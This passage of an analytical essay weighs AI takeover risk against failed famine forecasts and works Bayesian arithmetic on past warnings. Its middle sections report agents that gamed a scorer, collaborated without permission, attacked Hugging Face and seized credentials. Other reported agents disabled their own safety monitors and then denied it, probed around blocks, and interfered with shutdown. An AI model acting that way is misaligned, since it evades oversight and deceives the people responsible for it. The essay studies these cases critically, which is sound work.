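In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow also asked what rational agents with random desires would do, and found that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open later. The other tendencies on Bostrom's list did not follow, and Gallow concluded that the result supports Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

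Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the claim about preserving goals. If an agent wants to make paperclips but abandons that goal at noon, it can do everything the goal requires before noon, and afterward it can't fail to pursue a goal it no longer has. On their view, the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has. A critic might answer that an agent which sees the change coming and does nothing has already neglected future paperclips. One reader commenting on the paper replied more practically that developers will probably build systems that protect their own preferences anyway, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that aren't.

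Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Sharadin examines accounts based on making the goal more likely to be achieved and on fitting the goal, and argues that neither supports the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

Even a system that seeks power might leave people alive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. States also hold back because they trade with one another and fear retaliation, and a superintelligent system might have neither reason. But even modest concern for people would be enough to keep it from killing them if keeping them alive required little sacrifice.

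These objections weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. They do less to restore the comparison with copper, because an AI system with even a slight tendency to work against correction would still differ from copper, which has none.

### Opponents that adapt

Some threats to food production have adapted to people's attempts to stop them. In the 1970s the brown planthopper, an insect, destroyed rice across Indonesia. Breeders released a resistant variety, but within about three years the insects could feed on it. Breeders then released another, and in 1986 the government banned 57 pesticides that had been killing the planthopper's predators. Despite these outbreaks, Indonesia's rice harvest roughly doubled between 1970 and 1985. The sceptic can fairly say that human ingenuity beat an adapting pest here, though breeders had to solve much the same problem repeatedly.

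Antibiotics have a similar history. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the share of staphylococcus samples resistant to penicillin rose from about 14% in 1946 to nearly 60% in 1948. Chemists developed methicillin to treat these infections, and within about two years doctors found bacteria that resisted it. Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2022 that drug-resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Even so, infections kill a far smaller share of people than they did before antibiotics.

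Invasive species can be just as hard to stop. In 1950 the Australian government released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had spread and rabbits had become more resistant. Australia still has a great many rabbits, but they have not ended farming there.

In war the opponent can plan. In 1942 German submarines began carrying receivers that detected British radar, so their crews could dive before an aircraft arrived. Early the next year the Allies switched to a shorter wavelength that the receivers couldn't pick up. In May 1943 the Germans lost 41 submarines and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic. The Allies won through ingenuity, but human ingenuity can't guarantee a good outcome for everyone in a war, because both sides use it.

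People therefore had less success against opponents that adapt than against scarcity. Their solutions stopped working, and they had to keep developing new ones. But pathogens, pests and rabbits have very rarely brought down a society, let alone humanity. A sceptic who compares AI with bacteria instead of copper can still expect humanity to survive, though with heavier and more lasting losses.

That comparison may be too reassuring, because bacteria can't plan. Doctors control HIV by giving patients three drugs at once, since the virus is very unlikely to acquire all the necessary mutations together. Combining defences may work less well against an opponent that can reason, because it can look for gaps in one defence at a time and record what it finds. But people build AI systems, can read much of their written reasoning, and can retrain them. Doctors have no such control over bacteria, and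 neither side in a war has it over the other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents working around restrictions on a large scale. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, study it for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

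Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They soon learned to produce the codes by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject those codes. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. But OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that made this check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

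These counts of motives are rough. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they did not have time to check its classifications carefully.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

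It is less clear whether the agents worked against attempts to stop them. Earlier agents had built a message board in May, and OpenAI wiped it in early July while repairing its systems. By 8 July agents had found another way to communicate. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained these new agents while the earlier board still existed. They may have picked up the habit in training, without knowing that anyone had tried to stop it and without intending to evade control.

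For much of the time, people did not try hard to stop the agents. OpenAI reports that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, some of those still running recorded that they had lost access and waited. Other agents went on to gain control of part of OpenAI's own research computers, and the company did not detect this until 19 July.

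The agents sought access and credentials, as Omohundro's argument predicts, but some also volunteered for experiments likely to wreck their own runs, because the results would help the others. The argument can account for this because it treats survival only as a means, and an agent that values the group's success may do more for it by ending its own run. But since the argument fits both self-protection and self-sacrifice, it doesn't predict very precisely what a system will do.

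### Ambition or a badly designed test

People who worry about AI risk can point out that the agents went far beyond what anyone had authorised in pursuing their goals. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering whatever might be useful to the group, such as information, access and credentials. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR examined, 66 showed an interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, a goal nobody had given them.

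A sceptic can reply that the test conditions made cheating almost certain. OpenAI told the agents to hack, switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, and used a published benchmark whose developers had unintentionally included many impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). On this reading, the agents were only trying to score well and had no aim that would outlast the test.

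OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test, and it did not let the outside investigators examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained about these limits and about OpenAI's power to redact the report. One of them still agreed with much of the sceptic's account, and wanted companies to stop using the hacking test because so many of its tasks are impossible.

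The two readings are compatible. Omohundro argued that a narrow goal can give a system reasons to acquire more power than its task seems to need, and a test score is a very narrow goal. But the sceptic is right that the source of the behaviour affects how easily developers can fix it. Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that earlier training may have rewarded cheating that the scorer failed to notice, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Developers can look for such rewards and remove them, but a lasting aim that a system concealed from them would be much harder to find. The investigators found little sign of such an aim, and the agents rarely tried to deceive people, although they tried hard to deceive an automated scorer.

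### Other incidents in 2026

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents, according to *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026). The tests gave the agents a lot of freedom and involved real outside systems. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. That is more troubling than deceiving a scorer, because the target was a human being.

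Two cases from October most closely match the fear that AI will act against oversight. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had told an agent not to send messages on a workplace chat app. The agent treated this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. Both agents were doing ordinary coding jobs, so an impossible hacking test can't explain their behavior. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or have a tendency to evade monitoring.

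In another case, OpenAI found that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised person, but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions, but is unsure.

The clearest example of agents responding to countermeasures involves another developer's model. In October the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark the problems were supposed to come from. Andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that when the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the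 substitution and found their way back to the real one. When the researchers blocked that route, the agents tried others. The agents were persistent, but the researchers had instructed them to be. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

A list of incidents has the same weakness as a list of failed prophecies, because it includes only the cases that went wrong. By August METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and by October OpenAI's public list had 19. Nobody can turn these figures into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed properly. The lists may also be incomplete. Financiarul reports that OpenAI published four cases from June in October, and that it had discovered three of them only in August or September.

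### Defenders with AI of their own

Sceptics reply that defenders will have AI too. If attackers and defenders improve at the same pace, the contest may stay as even as the one between doctors and bacteria. A test by OpenAI gives this some support. The company ran its current monitoring system on records of the July attack and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not been running such monitors on the hacking test.

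This defence works only if the defending system is reliable. In one of the June cases, an agent found a way around a block and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The AI model that was supposed to check its work did not consistently report the misconduct, according to Financiarul. The METR investigators could not rule out that the model they used for analysis had misled them. Soldiers seldom face the risk that their own radar will help the enemy. Developers can reduce this risk in AI monitoring by using weaker models or models from other companies, though a weaker model may miss what a stronger one is doing.

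Companies also have to keep the defences switched on, and whether they do depends partly on commercial pressure. OpenAI did pause some of its training after the attack, and it now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools.

### From theory to observation

In 2008 Omohundro could only reason about what advanced systems would do. By November 2026 there was direct evidence for some parts of the argument and very little for others:

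| What an AI system would have to do to take over | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Get around restrictions to complete a task | Observed repeatedly, with models from several companies |
| Gather access that its task does not require | Observed in the Hugging Face attack |
| Cooperate with other agents without permission | Observed among about 1,200 agents |
| Disable systems that monitor it | Two cases at OpenAI, with the cause unknown |
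| Resist shutdown | Some laboratory tests, with disputed interpretation |
| Pursue a hidden aim across many separate tasks | Not shown in any of these incidents |
| Keep control while capable people try to take it back | Not shown |

The laboratory evidence on shutdown is ambiguous in the same way as the Hugging Face attack. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some OpenAI models had interfered with a shutdown script to finish their tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined a similar set-up and found that unclear instructions caused the behaviour they saw. When they told the model plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it complied.

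The bottom two rows matter most for a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were poorly supervised for several days, but they still lost their access once people recognised the intrusion. They also got in one another's way and spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not running. A system able to defeat governments and armies would have to be far more competent, and we can't tell from these incidents whether it would try to.

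The incidents make it hard to argue that AI resembles copper. Agents have found other methods after people blocked the ones they were using, even if they did so for a test score. A sceptic who wants to argue from the past now needs to cite pests, pathogens and wars rather than metal prices. Ingenuity has usually kept people alive in those contests, but no opponent was more intelligent than the people fighting it.

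## Putting a number on past failures

A reader who accepts that AI-risk claims resemble the failed resource-collapse forecasts in some ways may still not know how far to lower her estimate of the risk. Simple arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most. The inputs below are illustrations unless a source is named, and readers can replace them with their own.

### Ten failures

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause the kind of catastrophe people warn about. How far new evidence should move her depends on how firmly she holds that view. Statisticians often represent both the estimate and its firmness with a Beta distribution, which is defined by two numbers. Under Beta(1, 9), she is as confident as if she had already seen ten comparable warnings, one of which came true.

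Now add ten failed forecasts. If each counts fully, she has seen one success in 20 cases, and her estimate falls to 5%. Partial pooling counts the less similar cases at less than full weight. If each failure has weight w, her new estimate is:

p = 1 / (10 + 10w)

At half weight, the ten failures count as five, and the estimate is 1/15, or 6.7%. At one-fifth weight, they count as two, and the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%.

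The result also depends on how much evidence her starting estimate represents:

| Weight of the 10% starting estimate | Ten failures at full weight | At half weight | At one-fifth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cases | 1.7% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Ten cases | 5.0% | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| Fifty cases | 8.3% | 9.1% | 9.6% |

Ten failures is a generous count. Ehrlich's two failed forecasts, the *New Republic*'s age of famine and Ripley's vanished species make four, which would lower the estimate to 7.1% even if each counted in full. A longer search would find more failures, but it might also find warnings that came true.

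Nobody can measure w, but it should be higher where the reasons the old forecasts failed also apply to AI. She might choose a weight of one-half for a gradual loss of control, and one-fifth or less for a takeover that leaves no chance to correct mistakes.

Pooling also does little to settle the dispute between sceptics and worriers. If each side's estimate carries the weight of ten cases, adding ten failed forecasts at full weight halves both estimates. The medians of 0.12% and 20% from the adversarial collaboration would become 0.06% and 10%, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

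### Forecasts that copied one another

Ten failed forecasts are weaker evidence if the forecasters all made the same mistake. Many pessimists of the time worked from the same population figures and read one another's books. When farmers raised their yields faster than expected, every forecast of famine failed together.

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives a formula for how much a group of similar experts is worth. If there are N equally good experts and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, together they are worth this many independent ones:

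N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation between experts, ρ, ranges from 0, where they are independent and all of them count, to 1, where they only repeat one another and count as one. If two independent, well-calibrated experts start from even odds and arrive at 70% and 80%, Kahn's model combines their forecasts into 90%, because each has evidence that the other lacks. If ρ were instead 0.95, the combined forecast would be 76%, close to the simple average of 75%.

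Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one household, so the reader can also apply it to a count of failures. Ten failures with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent cases. Adding these to the starting ten gives an estimate of 1/11.8, or about 8.5%. If the reader also gives the 1.8 cases half weight because famine is only partly like AI, her estimate is 9.2%.

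Any number of experts counts as at most 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, a sceptic could list a thousand failed forecasts and they would count as no more than two independent ones, which leaves the estimate at 8.3%. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, also found that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

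Nobody has measured the correlation between forecasts of catastrophe, but 0.5 is not an extreme guess. Gaba's *Question the Consensus of Experts* cites earlier research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. At that level, ten forecasts provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, though Gaba's own rule of thumb is that ten similar experts may provide as much as two or three independent ones.

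Copying is a good reason to trust the forecasters less. But when ten people copy a mistaken forecast of one famine, the world has still avoided only one famine.

The same correction applies to people who warn about AI. With a correlation of only 0.1, the more than 1,200 AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" count as about ten independent experts, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as two. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that people's predictions become more correlated when they can see one another's, and that the group's accuracy can then fall. In Kahn's simulations, treating forecasters as independent worked well when they were, but gave much worse results as the correlation and the number of forecasters rose.

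### What an unreliable alarm is worth

When we pool old forecasts, we treat them as past cases. We can also treat a new warning as testimony and ask how much to trust the people giving it.

Suppose that before she hears any warnings, the reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a development like AI is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such developments, 50 would be dangerous. If experts sound a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real, they will warn about 45 of these. How much their warning should worry her depends on how often they also warn about the 950 safe ones:

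| Share of safe cases in which experts warn | Correct warnings | False alarms | Chance that a warning is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| 80% | 45 | 760 | 5.6% |

Statisticians summarise this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The warning's ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, in the top row and 90/80, or about 1.1, in the bottom row. A warning with a ratio of 1 would leave her estimate at 5%.

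A poor record therefore lowers the estimate of someone who had trusted the experts from 19% almost to the 5% she started with, but not below it. Her estimate would fall below 5% only if the experts warned less often when the danger is real than when it isn't, and Ehrlich's failures don't suggest that.

This seems to conflict with pooling, where enough failures can push the estimate arbitrarily close to zero. A hundred independent failures at full weight would reduce 10% to 0.9%. The results differ because pooling treats the failures as evidence about the world, so the weight each one gets depends mainly on how similar the mechanisms are. The false-alarm rate depends instead on how similar the forecasters are, and the estimate stops falling once she gives their warnings no weight.

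The false-alarm rate is the share of safe developments that experts warned about, not the share of warnings that failed. Suppose critics have found eight false alarms. If there were 40 safe developments in the same period, the rate is 20%, but if there were only ten, it is 80%. The rate is hard to work out from lists of past panics, because they leave out the harmless inventions that worried nobody. A critic who sees that every warning on the list failed might mistakenly put the rate at 100%. Experts' warnings about AI would then appear to lower the risk from 5% to 4.5%.

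People who worry about AI risk can misuse this method too, by treating experts' warnings as independent. If ten experts each gave an independent warning with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, the reader's estimate would rise from 5% to near-certainty. If the warnings have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much evidence as about 1.8 independent warnings, and her estimate rises to about 45%. The 45% figure also assumes a false-alarm rate of 20%, which nobody has shown.

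All of this applies to warnings that a listener has to take on trust. When METR describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, she can judge the evidence directly, and Ehrlich's record has little bearing on how much that evidence should change her mind.

### A record without extinctions

Any list of past threats will contain zero human extinctions, however dangerous the threats were, because an extinction would have left nobody to write the list.

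If 1,000 inhabited planets each face ten threats, and each threat has a 1% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 904 planets survive all ten. If the chance is 10%, about 349 survive. In either case, historians on every surviving planet will find ten past threats and no extinctions.

Philosophers disagree about whether people on such a planet should take their own survival as evidence that the threats were small. Even if they should, the evidence is modest, because surviving ten threats is about 2.6 times as likely if each carried a 1% risk as it is if each carried a 10% risk.

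This problem mostly doesn't affect famine forecasts, because most people would have survived the famines. But the harm Ehrlich predicted was much smaller than extinction. Two hundred million deaths, the lowest figure that fits his forecast, would have been about 6% of the world's population in 1968. To estimate the chance of extinction from disasters of this size, we would also need to know how often they would kill everyone. For example, if such a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and a one in 20 chance of killing everyone if it does, the chance of extinction is 0.25%.

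A permanent loss of human power could also happen without mass deaths, so a low estimate for extinction doesn't imply an equally low estimate for the whole AI-risk claim.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

The fullest attempt to estimate AI risk from reference classes is Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. It won a second prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest for work that might change the organization's views about AI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

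Freitas-Groff used five classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within 50 years:

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that it wiped out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats to humanity | Estimated risk from asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
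| Past inventions that could have seemed threatening | Chance of extinction, given that none has happened | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI incidents so far | Chance of 8 billion deaths, extrapolated from small accidents | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Defective products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, and deaths from defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

A sixth class, governments and corporations, served only to estimate how much of the world's resources AI might control.

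None of these classes consists of failed warnings. The closest is past inventions, which includes those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared. Freitas-Groff started from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which amounts to having seen half an extinction and half a safe outcome. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is:

0.5 / (1 + n) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

Nine safe inventions give an estimate of 1/20, or 5%. Different ways of counting give an n from about 80 to about 7, so the estimate ranges from 0.6% to 6.3%. Freitas-Groff chose the inventions partly by whether he could construct a story in which they led to something like extinction.

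The prior matters at least as much as the count. Beta(0.5, 0.5) starts at 50%, so Freitas-Groff expects the results to be too high. Someone who started at 10%, and gave that estimate the weight of a single case, would get 1% from the same nine inventions. But nine safe outcomes don't rule out a high risk. If each invention had a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still have about a 1% chance of surviving all nine. Freitas-Groff treats figures like this 40% as upper limits, not likely values.

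The estimate for the class of capable species depends just as heavily on which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff points out that humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and that the other seven have not, as far as he knows, caused any extinctions. Averaged over all eight, the figure falls to about 6%, and averaged over some 450 species of primate, to 0.1%. Sceptics can argue that humans are an unusual case, but worriers can answer that humans are also the most intelligent species and therefore the best comparison for superhuman AI.

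Large animals fared worst where humans appeared suddenly. Between 62 and 80% of them died out in the Americas and Australia, compared with 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees this as a rough historical parallel to the fear of a fast takeoff.

The other classes are weaker guides. Freitas-Groff expects the known threats to give too low a figure, because a goal-seeking AI system might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. For AI incidents, he tried to extrapolate from a handful of deaths to 8 billion, but none of the statistical distributions he used passed a test of fit. Most product defects are also far from catastrophic. More than half of car models are recalled at some point, but few of those defects kill anyone.

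Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His averages range from about 0.03% to 4%, and most of that difference comes from how he averaged. An ordinary average adds the figures and divides by how many there are, so it depends mostly on the largest ones. A geometric average multiplies the figures and takes a root, so very small ones lower it much more. For 10% and 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric average is about 0.3%.

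Freitas-Groff calls the work a "rough, non-academic exercise" that required many subjective decisions, and advises readers to adjust the figures for other evidence. He concludes that history gives some reason to doubt estimates in the middle or high double digits, but that the risk is too large to dismiss as far-fetched. The tournament medians through 2100 for experts and superforecasters both fall within his range. A critic who quotes only his extinction figures omits his much higher estimates, from 5 to 60%, of the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control.

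### Multiplying the chances of failure

We can also divide the danger into stages and estimate the probability of each. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive: technical barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that are safe for humanity, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Disaster requires all four to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have.

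If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The result depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 10% chance of failing and rises to 66% if each has a 90% chance.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 6.25% is too low even for someone with no view about any of the four. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI has safe goals. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on such AI, that half is useless once efforts to give AI safe goals have failed, so oversight has a 75% chance of failing and the risk of disaster rises to 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. Grossi also considers three equally likely kinds of oversight: one that depends on such AI, one that amounts to banning the research, and one that needs neither. Once the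 earlier safeguards have failed, only the third kind could still work, so oversight has an 83% chance of failing and the risk rises to 10.4%.

Cappelen and colleagues could reply that they had already defined oversight's 50% as its chance of working after everything else had failed. Grossi's argument would then be a reason to think 50% was too generous. His argument also relies on the principle that options should be treated as equally likely when we know nothing about them, which he admits is controversial.

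Unknown ways to survive cause a bigger problem. Adding one with a 50% chance of working lowers the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four, each with a 50% chance, lowers it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for choosing a figure for the unknown ways, and so none for the total risk. There may also be unknown dangers, which would raise the risk.

The stages can also affect one another. Grossi suggests that nuclear accidents reduced funding for reactor research, which may have left the world with older, less safe designs. An attempt to ban powerful AI could similarly weaken research on controlling it, leaving people less prepared if the ban failed.

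Past resource forecasts affect more than one stage of such a model. Suppose that the world's success in avoiding the famine Ehrlich predicted makes the reader more confident that governments will act in time, so she lowers the chance that a ban fails from 50% to 40%. The risk of disaster falls from 6.25% to 5%. But the same history shows people getting around physical limits, so she should also be less confident that technical barriers will stop AI. If she raises the chance that they fail from 50% to 60%, the risk goes back up to 6%, almost its original level.

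### Whether anyone can check these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using any of these figures in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that even a forecaster's record on other questions can't show whether her estimate of a very small risk is right. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell that the other was better, and under another rule, about a trillion. Someone could therefore have an excellent record and still say 1% when the true probability was one in a million.

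They also think scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the first of these rules, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability can never recover her score if it happens, while one who overstates a tiny risk loses almost nothing. Asteroids are an exception, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable record of small losses of control over superhuman AI.

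This is a strong argument against treating 4%, or 0.03%, as a measurement, but it doesn't support a low estimate over a high one. A commenter on the essay similarly questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing assumptions than for finding the true probability. For example, a critic who cites ten failed forecasts to move from 10% to almost zero must have assumed more than those ten failures.

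### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Lists of failed warnings usually leave out warnings that came true, so estimates based on them tend to be too low. If the reader adds one success to her ten failures, her count becomes two successes in 21 cases, and her estimate rises from 5% to 9.5%.

A reader can also count the same failures twice. Suppose she lowers her estimate from 19% to 5.6% because ten failed forecasts show that experts raise too many false alarms. If she then pools the same ten failures at full weight, she halves her estimate to 2.8%. The second reduction is justified only if the failures also show that the world is safer than she thought.

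| Mistake | Result | Result without the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Counting forecasts that copied one another as independent | 5% | 8.5% |
| Leaving out a warning that came true | 5% | 9.5% |
| Treating the share of warnings that failed as the false-alarm rate | 4.5% | 19%, if experts warned about a fifth of safe cases |
| Discounting twice for the same failures | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Taking zero past extinctions to mean zero risk | 0% | 5%, after nine safe inventions on Freitas-Groff's method |
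| Using the chance of mass death as the chance of extinction | 5% | 0.25%, if one such disaster in 20 kills everyone |
| Counting ten experts' warnings about AI as independent | Almost 100% | 45% |

A worrier can also wrongly give the failures no weight. Her estimate then stays at 10%, which is closer to 8.5% than the sceptic's 5% is. But to justify it, she would have to show that nothing that kept people fed in the 1970s could help us control AI.
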